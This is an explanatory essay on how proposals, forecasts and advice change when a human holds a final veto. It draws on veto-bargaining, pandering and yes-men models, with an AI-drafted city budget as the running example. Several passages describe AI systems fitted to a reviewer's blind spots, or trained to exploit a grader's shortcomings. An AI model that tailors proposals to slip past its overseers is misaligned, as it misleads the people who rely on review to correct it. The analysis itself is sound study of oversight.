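# How proposals, forecasts and arguments change when a human holds the final veto

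## What a layered decision with a final human veto is

A *layered decision mechanism* is any procedure in which several stages act in turn on one decision. For example, someone drafts an option, someone else forecasts its effects, a third party checks it against the rules, and a human decides at the end. That human holds a veto if he or she can accept or reject the result but cannot rewrite it. Ministers, grant committees and company boards have long worked this way, but software now does much of the earlier work. Russia's finance minister, Anton Siluanov, said that AI already advises officials on how to distribute spending across budget lines, while a human always makes the final decision (Lenta.ru, 2026, *Силуанов рассказал о помощи искусственного интеллекта при работе над бюджетом*).

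People whose work is subject to a final veto usually have some idea of what tends to pass, and programs can learn the same pattern from past decisions. This may change their work, not necessarily for the better. To judge how large that effect is, we first need to know how the arrangement works without it.

### A city spending plan

A city could set next year's budget in layers. An AI system drafts a plan from the departments' requests and last year's accounts. A *decision market*, in which people trade forecasts of what will follow from each possible decision, then estimates the plan's effect. Traders might bet on the city's year-end unemployment rate if the plan is adopted, and separately on the rate if it is not. (A statistical forecasting model could make this estimate instead.) An automated check tests whether the sums add up and whether each item stays within its legal limit. A plan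 that passes this check goes to the finance director, who accepts or rejects it. If she rejects it, last year's budget carries over.

Only one of the market's two bets can ever pay out. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) describes the usual rule for handling this. If the policy goes ahead, the market on its effects stays open until the outcome is known. If the policy is rejected, that market closes, because its condition can no longer be met. In that account the market's result determines the decision, whereas in the city it is only advice, much as in *PIP-72*, a pilot proposed to the cryptocurrency project Velora. The pilot would run a market for seven days and then recommend a vote in favour of a proposal if the market's estimate of its impact was +1% or better, a vote against at −1% or worse, and neither in between. Voters could ignore the recommendation.

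The AI system is the *proposer*, the finance director is the *reviewer*, and every stage before her is *upstream*. The *outside option* is whatever happens if the reviewer says no, which here is last year's budget. Calling software a proposer implies nothing about its intentions. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) follows the same convention, using "plans" to mean that an AI agent produces outputs that people would associate with planning if a human had produced them.

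A plan counts as good if it would leave the city better off than the outside option, and as bad if it would leave the city worse off. The reviewer can make two kinds of error. A *false pass* is a bad proposal that she accepts, and a *false veto* is a good proposal that she rejects. Statisticians would call these "Type I" and "Type II" errors, but the literature is inconsistent about which is which. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) uses "Type I" for the rejection of a good project, while *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (Li and Hai, 2026), which builds on the same model, uses it for the acceptance of a bad one.

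Kingsland, a Georgia city of 20,000, is a real example of a bad proposal being approved. Tom's Hardware reported in *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance* that ChatGPT wrote the city's water backflow ordinance from a one-sentence prompt, then offered a fee resolution. The city council approved the package almost verbatim two weeks later. The water superintendent had read the ordinance before it went to the council. When reporters asked him about the fees, he did not recognise a $50 inspection fee, and he said a $25 annual registration fee was a mistake because residents should have paid it only once. False vetoes are seldom discovered this way, because nobody sees what the rejected plan would have done.

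### What a veto is not

The first thing a veto lacks is the power to amend. The Kingsland ordinance may have been better than no ordinance even if the fee was wrong, and a reviewer who could amend it would strike out the fee and keep the rest. With only a veto, the reviewer has to compare the whole plan with what happens if it is rejected, and may reasonably accept a plan with a known flaw.

Procedures that allow resubmission blur the line between vetoing a proposal and writing it. *Advancing Model Research in AgentX* (2026) describes a system that automates research on recommender systems, in which one component assembles a research proposal and a separate Auditor reviews it. The assembler revises and resubmits until the Auditor approves and the automated checks pass, or until it reaches a limit on time or revisions. One draft, for instance, targeted a different prediction task from the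 problem it was supposed to repair. The Auditor writes none of the final text, but if it rejects enough drafts and explains why each time, it comes close to writing the proposal itself.

Choosing from a list also differs from holding a veto. In 2025, Optimism, a cryptocurrency network that gives grants to software projects, ran an experiment with futarchy, or government by decision market. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, the market and a human grants council each picked 5 projects from the same 22. A council member who turned down one project could consider another, so each project competed with 21 others. The finance director can only choose between the plan and last year's budget. If that budget is poor enough, her best choice is to accept the plan, even if it would have lost an open contest.

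An audit checks decisions after they are made, and usually only a sample of them. Gitcoin's *AI Agents and Public Goods* describes a funding scheme called deep funding, in which competing AI models estimate how much credit each piece of software deserves and a human jury checks a random sample of the results. This takes far less time than reviewing everything, but it lets most errors through at first. The models have no way to predict which of their answers a juror will read.

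### The baseline: nobody anticipates the reviewer

Suppose first that the people who prepare the plans don't think about the finance director who will receive them. Sah and Stiglitz's model of fallible organisations makes the same assumption, and it applies here almost unchanged. In the model, a decision maker reviews a stock of good and bad projects but can't distinguish them perfectly. She approves good projects more often than bad ones, but sometimes rejects good ones and approves bad ones.

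Let *g* be the share of good plans among those that reach the reviewer, after the forecast and the automated check have done their work. She passes a good plan with probability *a* and a bad one with probability *e*. Out of all the plans, a share *ga* is good and passes, and a share (1 − *g*)*e* is bad and passes. The chance that an accepted plan is good is therefore

P(good | pass) = *ga* / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)*e*)

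Here is an invented example. Let 80% of plans be good, and let the director pass 95% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. For every 100 plans:

| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good plans | 76 | 4 (false vetoes) | 80 |
| Bad plans | 2 (false passes) | 18 | 20 |
| Total | 78 | 22 | 100 |

Of the 78 accepted plans, 76 (97.4%) are good, compared with 80% of plans before the review. Passing the review raises the odds that a plan is good from 4:1 to 38:1, a factor of 9.5, which is *a* divided by *e*. The strength of a pass as evidence therefore depends on how differently the reviewer treats good and bad plans, and we learn very little about it from how often she says yes.

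*Structure Before Intelligence* (2026) describes a system that controls which results an AI-run scientific workflow may release. Its last stage is an AI reviewer, which software consults only when no mandatory check has failed or is missing. The reviewer's instructions are to approve candidates that meet this condition, and it approved every candidate it saw. The paper attributes the approval rate to this structure and makes no safety claim for the reviewer. In the formula, a reviewer who passes everything has *a* = *e* = 1, so P(good | pass) equals *g*, and any confidence in the output comes from the earlier stages.

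### What the veto is worth

A higher share of good plans among the accepted ones is pleasant, but it is not the same as a gain, because the 4 good plans that the director rejected have dropped out of the count. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, weigh the two errors against each other and then weigh the gains from more evaluation against its cost. For a single veto the same bookkeeping fits on one line. Let *L* be the loss when a bad plan goes through and *B* the benefit when a good one does, both measured against last year's budget, and let *c* be the cost of one review. Compared with waving every plan through, the veto is worth

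V = (1 − *g*)(1 − *e*)*L* − *g*(1 − *a*)*B* − *c*

per plan: losses avoided, minus benefits forgone, minus the cost of review. That cost includes the delay as well as the director's salary.

With the numbers above, 100 reviews avoid 18 losses and forgo 4 benefits. If reviewing used no resources, the veto would be worthwhile as soon as a bad plan did more than about 0.22 times as much harm as a good plan does good. If each review uses resources worth 5% of *B*, the threshold rises to 0.5. It also rises as the earlier stages improve, because the director has fewer bad plans to catch. If 98 plans in 100 are good, the same director, judging as accurately as before, stops fewer than 2 bad plans and almost 5 good ones. Even if reviewing uses no resources, the veto is then worthwhile only when a bad plan does at least 2.7 times as much harm as a good plan does good.

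The same arithmetic applies to adding a second reviewer after the first. Sah and Stiglitz call an arrangement in which every level must approve a *hierarchy*, and they show that it rejects more good projects and accepts fewer bad ones than an arrangement in which a single approval is enough. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) describes such serial approval as a conservative system for this reason. In the example, a second director just as good as the first, with independent errors, would stop an average of 1.8 of the remaining bad plans and 3.8 of the good ones. The share of good plans among those accepted would rise to 99.7%, but the city would be worse off unless the harm from a bad plan were more than twice the benefit from a good one.

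Assuming that errors are independent is optimistic. Li and Hai collected 174,384 accept-or-reject votes from 28 language models on four tasks with known answers, including code review and fact checking. They estimated an average correlation of about 0.6 in the underlying errors between openly available models from different families. Between repeated runs of a single model, the median correlation was 1. When errors overlap like this, a rule that everyone must approve lets through more bad cases than multiplying the separate error rates would suggest. Li and Hai measured only models, and the overlap between a human and an automated check could be smaller or larger. Still, the director's *e* should refer to the bad plans that reach her, because the bad plans that pass the check are not a random sample of all bad plans.

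### The assumption that fails

The analysis so far treats *g*, *a* and *e* as fixed numbers. In particular, it assumes that proposals do not depend on the reviewer, so a stricter or more careless finance director would receive the same plans. One extension that Sah and Stiglitz listed for their model in 1985 was to let the mix of available projects depend on the incentives of the people who develop them, and so partly on how likely each type of project is to be approved.

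*Anticipation* means shaping upstream work to fit a prediction of what the reviewer will accept. It can change the mix of plans, and with it *g*. It can also change what bad plans look like, which raises *e* even if the reviewer is as careful as before. She may also become less careful through automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of checking it. Once *g* or *e* depends on who the reviewer is, we can't apply last year's pass rates to this year's plans.

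Reviewers are quite predictable, at least in decentralised organisations that decide by vote. *DAO-AI* (2025) tested an AI agent on past governance proposals and found that its choices matched the final outcome in 92.5% of cases, against 76.6% for the average human voter. That figure should be compared with how often such votes pass, since a program that always answered "yes" might also do well. But a proposer hoping for approval only needs the prediction to be right, even if the method behind it is that simple.

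Dependence on the reviewer can come about in three ways, and none of them requires an intent to deceive.

One reason proposals change under a veto is deliberate strategy. The officials who instruct the city's AI system know that the director turns down any plan with a tax rise in it, so they tell the system to leave out a flood barrier that only a tax rise could pay for. Nobody has lied to her, but the plan she sees is missing its best item. The Optimism experiment selected projects by the market's own ranking, with no human veto, and its forecasts were about $200 million too high in total. Optimism lists several possible reasons, including strategic trading to influence the top five places, the incentive for participating projects to game the result, and the use of play money. The case therefore shows a motive for strategic behavior more clearly than it shows an effect.

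Training or selecting a system on past approvals has a similar effect, even without a strategist. Suppose the city tries several versions of its drafting system and keeps whichever one won the most approvals last year. After a few rounds, it has a system fitted to the director's taste and blind spots, although no one set out to build one. Some funding schemes select this way on purpose. *Distilled Human Judgment*, a post by an Ethereum Foundation employee, proposes that humans make a small share of the decisions and that the models that best predict those decisions get influence over the rest. This is a sensible way to extend human judgments that are sound, but it also rewards models for reproducing any mistakes in them. Reid and colleagues describe the corresponding hazard in training, where learning from a grader's signal pushes a model towards behaviour that exploits the grader's shortcomings.

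Something similar can happen within a single draft. In *AstroReview* (2025), an AI system revises proposals for telescope time in response to simulated reviewers. When a reviewer objected without citing the exact passage at fault, the system tended to edit unrelated sections and occasionally altered text that had been correct, though it had no plan to please anyone. The revisions became more precise after the developers required reviewers to cite the passage.

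The remaining way is institutional habit. Perhaps the director's predecessor liked plans with no more than ten new items, and the departments still send ten. They are no longer predicting anything, just following a template. Reid and colleagues report a similar pattern in organisations that want to use AI agents. Risk assessors will not authorise a system whose possible actions they cannot list in advance, so organisations usually restrict the agent until it fits a traditional risk assessment. This gets systems approved, and it may do little harm where the task suits a narrow agent. But the proposals that reach the assessors then tend to be for narrow, procedural jobs, and an assessor who looks only at those proposals cannot tell what the departments have stopped asking for.

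## Choosing proposals that the reviewer will accept

Deliberate strategy is the easiest to model of the ways proposals come to depend on the reviewer. Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political resource allocation, controlled agendas, and the status quo*, introduced the framework that most later work on vetoes starts from. In their model, one side makes a single proposal, and the other accepts it or keeps the status quo. The proposer knows exactly what the other side wants.

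### An offer at the limit

As an invented example, suppose the city's plan is a single number, the extra spending in millions over last year's budget, so the outside option is 0. The finance director wants 3, and the departments, which tell the AI system what to draft, want 10. Each side judges a plan only by its distance from its own ideal.

If the director rejects the plan, she ends up 3 away from her ideal. She will therefore accept anything between 0 and 6, and the departments ask for 6. She says yes, and is exactly as far from her ideal as before, only on the other side of it. (In practice the departments might ask for slightly less than 6, to give her a reason to prefer the plan.)

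Without a veto, the departments would have asked for 10 million. They asked for 4 million less because the director could veto the plan, although she never did. Yet she is no better off than if last year's budget had carried over, so the departments keep the whole gain from replacing it. If she could have amended the plan, she would have cut it to 3 million.

The baseline bookkeeping leaves out the 4 million because it treats the set of plans as fixed. By that count, a director's veto is a burden with no benefit if the director accepts every plan. If the city abolished the veto for that reason, the next plan would be for 10 million.

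Much depends on the outside option. Here are four versions of the example, with the same ideals of 3 and 10:

| Outside option | Plans she would accept | The departments ask for | Her distance from 3 if she rejects | Her distance from 3 in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | −6 to 12 | 10 | 9 | 7 |
| 0 | 0 to 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 to 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 to 4 | nothing | 1 | 1 |

In the top row, a rejection would cut spending by 6 million. The director dislikes that so much that she would accept the departments' ideal plan, so they propose it, just as they would without a veto. With an outside option of 0 or 2, her veto reduces the plan by 4 or 6 million, respectively. In the bottom row, she would accept nothing that the departments prefer to the status quo, so they don't submit a plan.

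The director rejects nothing in any of these cases, although her power ranges from none to decisive. Cameron and McCarty (2004), in *Models of Vetoes and Veto Bargaining*, conclude that we generally can't infer how powerful a veto is from how often its holder uses it. If a city's director has approved every plan for ten years, everyone may be taking her views into account, she may make no difference, or she may be signing whatever arrives. To tell these apart, we would need some idea of what the departments would have submitted without her.

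A veto also helps its holder in one direction only. If the director instead wants 10, the departments want 3, and the outside option is 0 again, she would accept anything up to 20. The departments ask for 3 and get it, and she can't get more by threatening to leave the city with nothing. Cameron and McCarty cite a study of US budget politics by Kiewiet and McCubbins, which found that the president's veto gave him strong influence when he wanted to cut spending and much less when he wanted to increase it.

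People may not bargain as coldly as this. In the ultimatum game, a laboratory experiment, one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the offer. A rejection leaves both with nothing. Proposers typically offer more than theory predicts, and receivers sometimes reject low offers. A finance director might likewise reject a plan for 6, or even for 5.5, if she felt that the departments were taking advantage of her. But the ultimatum game has no status quo that the experimenter can vary, and Cameron and McCarty knew of little or no experimental work on veto games when they wrote their review. The support they report for the theory comes mainly from records of real legislation.

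### Why reviewers reject anything at all

If proposers always knew the limit of what the reviewer would accept, there would be no vetoes. The usual explanation for vetoes is that proposers have to guess this limit. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, consider officials who put a budget to a popular vote without knowing who will turn out. Cameron and McCarty use a simpler version, in which the reviewer is one of two types and the proposer doesn't know which.

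Say the city has a new director, and the departments don't know whether the director's ideal is 2 or 3. Either director would approve a plan for 4, but only one whose ideal is 3 would approve a plan for 6. Asking for 4 leaves the departments 6 away from their own ideal of 10, while asking for 6 leaves them 4 away if the plan passes and 10 away if it fails. Asking for 6 is therefore better on average when the chance that the director's ideal is 2 is below one in three.

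If the departments think there is a 30% chance that the director is strict, they ask for 6, and 30% of such plans fail. If they think the chance is 40%, they ask for 4, and every plan passes. A stricter reputation can therefore eliminate vetoes. It also benefits a director who is in fact generous, because a plan for 4 is closer to her ideal than a plan for 6.

She therefore has a reason to build such a reputation. A director whose ideal is 3 might turn down a plan for 5, even though she prefers it to last year's budget, so that the departments ask for less next time. This is a false veto, as defined earlier, but a deliberate one. Cameron and McCarty describe models in which presidents do the same, and in which Congress concedes most at the start of a presidency, when a reputation will be useful for longest. McCarty tested this in 1997, using presidential support scores to approximate how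 close bills came to the president's position. The scores declined as expected when different parties held the presidency and Congress, but not when one party held both.

Announcing her ideal would not solve the director's problem, because if the departments believed whatever she said, a generous director would claim to be strict. Cameron and McCarty explain a model by Matthews in which a president's speech can still convey some information, but at most it separates presidents who would accept Congress's favourite bill from everyone else. A veto threat gets concessions because it rules out the most accommodating type of president, although a president may also issue one as a bluff.

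Some proposers want a rejection. Groseclose and McCarty modelled a Congress that sends the president a bill he is bound to veto, so that voters will see him as extreme, and found that presidents' approval ratings fell after vetoes. A city department could do the same by submitting a popular plan that the director will have to reject. A high veto rate is therefore also hard to interpret. It might come from proposers who misjudge the director, from a director building a reputation, or from departments that want her to look bad.

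Letting the departments propose again after a rejection changes nothing if everyone knows what everyone else wants. Cameron and McCarty report a proof by Primo that the proposer makes the same offer in every round. The last round leaves the director no better off than the status quo, so she gains nothing by waiting for it in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first round.

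Repeated offers affect the outcome when the proposer is unsure of the reviewer's ideal. *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2023) models a patient proposer who can make as many offers as he likes to a patient reviewer. The model has more than one *equilibrium*, meaning a pair of strategies in which neither side would gain by changing only its own. In one equilibrium, the proposer opens with a demanding offer and retreats quickly after each veto. The reviewer ends up with nearly her ideal, unless that ideal is extreme.

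In another equilibrium, the proposer does almost as well as if he could commit to a plan in advance. Suppose the status quo is still 0, the proposer's ideal is still 10, and the reviewer's ideal is either 4 or, more probably, 7. He first offers slightly less than 4, which only a reviewer whose ideal is 4 accepts. If she vetoes it, he learns that her ideal is 7 and asks for 10 from then on, since he knows she prefers 10 to the status quo. Ali and colleagues call this "leapfrogging". The outcome is close to what he would get by letting her choose between 4 and 10. Which equilibrium arises depends on what the two sides expect of each other, so a rule that allows resubmission could help either of them.

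### Advice from someone who wants the same project

In the cases so far, the two sides wanted different plans. *Pandering to Persuade* (Che, Dessein and Kartik, 2013) shows that a veto can distort what the reviewer hears even without that disagreement. In the paper's model, an adviser and a reviewer rank the available projects identically and differ only over the outside option, which is worth *b*₀ to the reviewer and nothing to the adviser. For example, a hiring committee and a dean might both want the best candidate, but only the dean has another use for the salary.

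The adviser knows what each project is worth and recommends one. The reviewer knows the odds but not the values, and she can't verify what he tells her. She either accepts his recommendation or takes the outside option.

In the paper's example, project one is worth 1 or 7 and project two is worth 4 or 6, each with equal probability and independently of the other. Project two is worth more on average (5 against 4). Suppose *b*₀ lies between 4 and 6.

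An honest adviser recommends project one when it is worth 7 and project two when project one is worth 1, because project two is worth either 4 or 6. A recommendation of project one is therefore always worth 7, and a recommendation of project two is worth 5 on average. As long as *b*₀ is at most 5, the reviewer does best by accepting whichever project he recommends, and an adviser who expects her to do so has no reason to be dishonest.

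When *b*₀ rises above 5, a reviewer who trusts the adviser to be honest accepts project one and vetoes project two every time. The adviser can predict this, so he knows that when project one is worth only 1, he gets 1 by recommending it and nothing by recommending project two. He would therefore recommend project one in every case. The reviewer would learn nothing from his recommendation, and she would veto project one too, because it is worth only 4 on average. Honest advice therefore fails even though both of them want the better project to be chosen.

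Between 5 and 5.5, the two can settle on an intermediate outcome, in which the reviewer always accepts project one and accepts project two with probability 1/4. Che and colleagues write this as (1, 1/4). If the projects are worth 1 and 4, the adviser can have 1 for certain or a one-in-four chance of 4. These have the same expected value, so he is willing to recommend either. If the projects are worth 1 and 6, he recommends project two because its expected value to him is 1.5. When project one is worth 7, he always recommends it.

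The reviewer must also be willing to accept project two some of the time and veto it the rest, which requires project two to be worth exactly *b*₀ on average when he recommends it. He brings this about by holding back some of the weak cases. When the values are 1 and 4, he recommends project one with probability

*p* = (2*b*₀ − 10) / (*b*₀ − 4)

For *b*₀ = 5.2 this gives *p* = 1/3. He then recommends project two only when project one is worth 1. In that case, he recommends project two every time if it is worth 6 and two-thirds of the time if it is worth 4, so a recommended project two is worth 5.2 on average. He now sometimes recommends project one when it is worth only 1, but a recommended project one still averages about 6.1, so she accepts it.

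This is *pandering*, in which the adviser recommends the option that is easier to get accepted although he knows that another is better. The higher *b*₀ is, the more he has to pander. At *b*₀ = 5.5, he recommends project one in two-thirds of the cases where the values are 1 and 4, and the average value of project one when he recommends it has also dropped to 5.5. When *b*₀ is above 5.5, no amount of pandering can make both recommendations good enough, and the reviewer rejects everything.

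The adviser panders towards project one, although it is worth less on average, because the reviewer judges a project by how good it looks once an honest adviser has picked it over the other. Project one scores 7 on that measure and project two scores 5. A risky project with a large possible payoff can therefore be easier to get past a reviewer than a solid one, because when the adviser recommends it, she can imagine that it has turned out well.

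Project two does gain something from the arrangement, because it would never pass if the adviser were honest. Che and colleagues apply this to a hiring committee that is considering a candidate from a less prestigious university. If the committee recommended such candidates whenever they were even slightly better than the others, the dean might reject them all, but some get the job if the committee recommends them only when they are much better.

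### What the expected veto costs the reviewer

We can calculate the reviewer's payoff at *b*₀ = 5.2 from this equilibrium and compare it with two alternatives. In one, she has no veto and the adviser chooses. In the other, she has a veto, but the adviser doesn't anticipate it and still recommends the better project. The four combinations of values are equally likely.

| Values of projects one and two | No veto | Veto, not anticipated | Veto, anticipated |
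|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 4 | 4 | 5.2 | 3.6 |
| 1 and 6 | 6 | 5.2 | 5.4 |
| 7 and 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 and 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Average | 6 | 6.1 | 5.75 |

The veto raises her average payoff by 0.1 if the adviser doesn't anticipate it, but lowers it by 0.25 if the adviser does. The loss comes from the first two rows. When the values are 1 and 6, she vetoes project two three-quarters of the time and gets 5.2 on average instead of 6. When they are 1 and 4, the adviser recommends project one a third of the time, and she accepts it even though it is the worst option.

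Her record of vetoes would show little sign of this. In 48 decisions with an adviser who doesn't anticipate her, she would on average veto 24 times, 12 of them falsely, and pass no bad projects. With an adviser who does anticipate her, she would veto only 15 times, 9 of them falsely, but pass 6 bad projects. Someone watching this record might conclude that the advice had improved.

A better outside option can leave the reviewer worse off too. As its value *b*₀ rises from 5 to 5.5, her payoff falls from 6 to 5.5, because the adviser panders more. Above 5.5, her payoff rises again, but only because she ignores his advice and always takes the outside option.

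All of this depends on the reviewer being unable to see what a project is worth. Che and colleagues note that the problem would be trivial if she observed the value of the recommended project, since she and the proposer agree about which project is best. With *b*₀ = 5.2, she would then reject only when the values are 1 and 4, and her average payoff would be 6.3, the highest of all. So the example's warning applies more to reviewers who judge a proposal by its type than to those who can inspect it, and real reviewers are somewhere in between.

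### When giving up the veto is better

Che and colleagues prove that the pattern in this example also holds for projects whose values vary continuously, under a condition that many standard distributions satisfy. Roughly, the condition is that learning that a project beats its rival by a wider margin never makes that project look worse. The adviser is honest when the outside option is poor and panders when it is middling, and advice fails completely when the outside option is good enough.

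For instance, suppose project two is worth between 0 and 1 and project one between 0.3 and 1.3, with all values equally likely, and *b*₀ is 0.8. Under their formula, the reviewer accepts project one every time and project two three times in four. The adviser therefore recommends project two only if it is worth at least a third more than project one. In this example he panders towards the project with the higher average, as one might expect.

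They also prove that whenever advice involves pandering, the reviewer would do strictly better by giving the adviser full authority over the choice. When the adviser recommends project two, the reviewer is indifferent between accepting and rejecting, so accepting it every time would leave her payoff unchanged, at 5.75 in the example. But if she promises beforehand to accept whatever he recommends, he no longer has a reason to pander, and her payoff rises to 6.

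Based on this result, Che and colleagues suggest that the reviewer first gather whatever information she can verify about the options, and then either let the adviser decide or keep the status quo. She shouldn't ask for a recommendation that she might turn down. They see this as one reason for "no strings attached" budgets. But once *b*₀ is above 6 in the example, she should keep the status quo, because it beats even the best project on average.

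She can do better than full delegation if she can keep a promise. Suppose she commits to accepting project one always and project two slightly more than one time in four. The adviser then strictly prefers to recommend the better project, and at *b*₀ = 5.2 her payoff is about 6.075. This promise is hard to keep, because an honestly recommended project two is worth only 5 and she would rather veto it each time. In the general model, the best rule still leaves some pandering, but less than without a commitment. She could implement it by appointing a deputy who values the outside option less than she does but more than the adviser does.

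In *Online Appendices for Pandering to Persuade*, Che, Dessein and Kartik (2011) consider a reviewer who alone knows her outside option. Her secrecy does not stop the adviser from pandering, because she will accept the better-looking project for a wider range of outside options. She would like him to think that her outside option is poor, but she would say so whether or not it was true, so he has no reason to believe her. If she refuses to delegate, he can infer that her outside option is good, and he panders more.

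The reviewer may be better off knowing less about the projects. The appendix considers two projects that look identical beforehand and a signal that indicates which is likely to be better, but not how the better one compares with the status quo. Seeing this signal never helps the reviewer and sometimes hurts her, because it makes one project easier to recommend than the other. Information about whether the better project beats the status quo can still be useful.

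The case for delegation depends heavily on the assumption that both sides want the same project, but departments tend to have pet projects. If we halve the adviser's benefit from project one and leave everything else unchanged, including *b*₀ = 5.2, he gets at most 3.5 from project one and at least 4 from project two. (The numbers are invented, but the setup follows the appendix.) If the reviewer delegates the decision to him, he picks project two every time, and she gets 5 on average.

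With a veto, she can get an average payoff of 5.5, compared with 5.2 if she rejected everything. This happens in the equilibrium where she accepts most often, taking project one every time and project two seven times in eight. The small risk of rejection makes the adviser indifferent between the projects when their values are 7 and 4, and he recommends project one in two-thirds of those cases. He is still pandering, in that he sometimes recommends a project he doesn't prefer because it is more likely to pass. But here pandering makes his advice more useful to her, because it pulls him away from his pet project.

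The appendix covers more general cases. If the two projects look identical to the reviewer and the adviser has a favourite, pandering always helps the reviewer and she shouldn't delegate. The same is true if he is strongly biased towards the better-looking project, because his recommendation of it loses credibility and he has to hold back from making it. If he favours the worse-looking project, delegation is better only when pandering is severe. The original result, that delegation is better whenever there is pandering, holds only if he has no favourite or is moderately biased towards the better-looking project.

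The theorem is therefore not a general argument against vetoes. In the city, it applies to a department that would choose the right project but ignores other uses for the money, not to one that would build itself a new headquarters. The models above assume that the director knows which kind of department she is dealing with, but she may not.

### Guessing what the reviewer thinks

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, gives a different reason for telling a superior what she wants to hear. When a firm rewards workers according to a supervisor's subjective judgement, they have an incentive to agree with her opinion, even if she has no taste for flattery. The firm needs these rewards to motivate workers, but the rewards also encourage them to conform. Prendergast shows that a firm may therefore do better without incentive contracts, so that its workers stay honest. He also expects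 the problem to push firms towards more centralised decisions.

Suppose a city budget analyst estimates that a flood barrier will cost 12 million, but has heard that the finance director expects about 8 million. If he thinks she will rate his work by how sensible it looks to her, he might report 9 million. She would then take his figure as independent support for her own, although it is partly based on hers. She loses information about the barrier whether or not she approves it.

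Che and colleagues point out that their adviser panders for a different reason, which is that he wants this particular decision to go through. He isn't trying to impress the reviewer, and he has no need to guess her private opinion, since the only thing he knows that she doesn't is what the projects are worth. He would pander in the same way to a reviewer with no view of her own about the projects. Full delegation removes his reason to pander because he no longer needs anyone's approval. It might do little for the analyst if the director still rates his work against her own opinion afterwards.

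A boss with yes-men could try keeping her opinion to herself. In a model discussed in Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men*, a boss who reveals her own estimate too early loses all ability to encourage effort, so she should hide it until the last possible moment. She should also try to stop employees from comparing their estimates, unless the benefits of teamwork are greater. Real bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear instead. The post suggests that they may want to show that they have their subordinates' full cooperation, or that their own bosses may judge them by comparing their opinions with those of other employees.

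## How an expected veto changes the effort put into proposals

In the bargaining and advice models above, the quality of each option is fixed, and the proposer only chooses which one to submit. In practice, a plan's quality depends on the work put into it. The city's budget analyst can visit the site of the flood barrier and collect quotes from builders, or he can copy an old figure. Whether an expected veto makes him work harder depends mainly on how much of his work the reviewer can see and how much he would lose if the plan were rejected.

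### Visible and hidden work

*Regulatory Quality Under Imperfect Oversight* (Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson, 2007) models an agency that drafts a regulation and an overseer, such as a court, that can only uphold it or strike it down. The overseer sees only some of the agency's work. A court can tell whether an agency followed the required procedures, compiled a detailed record and answered objections, but it is worse at judging the agency's science and never sees much of the informal analysis. Both sides think the regulation is improved by the work the overseer sees and by the work it doesn't, but only the agency has to do the work. They also disagree about how good a regulation has to be to be better than the status quo.

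The agency first decides whether to propose a regulation and how much visible and hidden effort to put into it. The overseer then sees the visible effort, infers the hidden effort, and upholds the regulation if it expects an improvement on the status quo.

Hidden effort can't influence the overseer's decision, so the agency makes it only to improve the regulation, and stops when another hour of work isn't worth the improvement. The overseer can predict this hidden effort, so it can estimate a regulation's quality from the visible effort, and it requires a minimum amount of visible effort. If the agency would have done that much anyway, the review changes nothing. Otherwise the agency either raises its visible effort to the minimum or proposes nothing. It never submits a regulation that it expects the overseer to reject, because the effort would be wasted.

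In an invented example, the departments put visible effort *x* and hidden effort *y* into the city's plan, and the plan's quality is 2√*x* + 2√*y*. Their payoff from an accepted plan is its quality minus their total effort, *x* + *y*. Without a review, they choose *x* = *y* = 1, because beyond that point another unit of effort adds less than one unit of quality.

Now suppose that last year's budget is worth 5 to the finance director, so she demands a quality of at least 5. She knows that *y* will be 1 whatever the departments promise, which contributes 2 to the quality. Visible work must supply the other 3, which requires *x* = 2.25.

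| | Visible effort | Hidden effort | Quality | Cost | Departments' payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Director demands 5 | 2.25 | 1 | 5 | 3.25 | 1.75 |
| Balanced effort | 1.5625 | 1.5625 | 5 | 3.125 | 1.875 |

The departments would prefer the balanced plan in the bottom row, and the director would be just as happy with it. But if she saw a visible effort of 1.5625, she would infer a hidden effort of 1, estimate the quality at 4.5 and reject the plan. She would be right, because departments that expected the plan to pass would have no reason to raise their hidden effort above 1.

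The difference in effort is small, but it matters when the departments are close to giving up. If last year's budget is worth between 1.75 and 1.875 to them, they submit nothing, although a balanced plan with a quality slightly above 5 would have left both sides better off. Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson prove that such missed agreements can occur in their general model. Abolishing the review would not produce that balanced plan either, because the departments would return to a quality of 4.

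Hidden effort stays at 1 in this example because every unit of effort costs the same. In the paper's model, each further unit costs more than the last, so visible work crowds out hidden work. Suppose the cost is (*x* + *y*)²/4. Without review, departments still choose *x* = *y* = 1, but to satisfy the director they raise *x* to about 4.2 and cut *y* to about 0.2. This costs them 4.8, compared with 2.4 for a balanced plan of the same quality. In the city, a department might submit long cost tables based on hardly any site visits.

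Even then, the plan is better than it would have been without a review, since the director would otherwise have rejected it. Visible work also doesn't always crowd out hidden work, and when the two reinforce each other strongly enough, effort on both rises. For example, if the departments have to visit the site to fill in the cost tables, requiring the tables also leads to the visits.

### Why the proposer gains nothing by hiding its work

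Bueno de Mesquita and Stephenson find that an agency is never worse off, and sometimes better off, if the overseer can see all of its effort. Even a lazy agency therefore gains nothing by hiding its work to avoid being asked for more. In the example, departments whose work was fully visible could satisfy the director with the balanced plan and end up with 1.875 instead of 1.75.

This result depends on the director being unable to commit to rejecting plans that she prefers to last year's budget. Suppose last year's budget is worth 1 to the departments. If she could commit to rejecting any plan with a visible effort below 4, they would be barely willing to comply, and she would get a quality of 6. But once she is offered a plan worth 5.5, she accepts it because she prefers it to last year's budget. The departments know this, so they aren't afraid that showing her more of their work will lead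 her to demand more.

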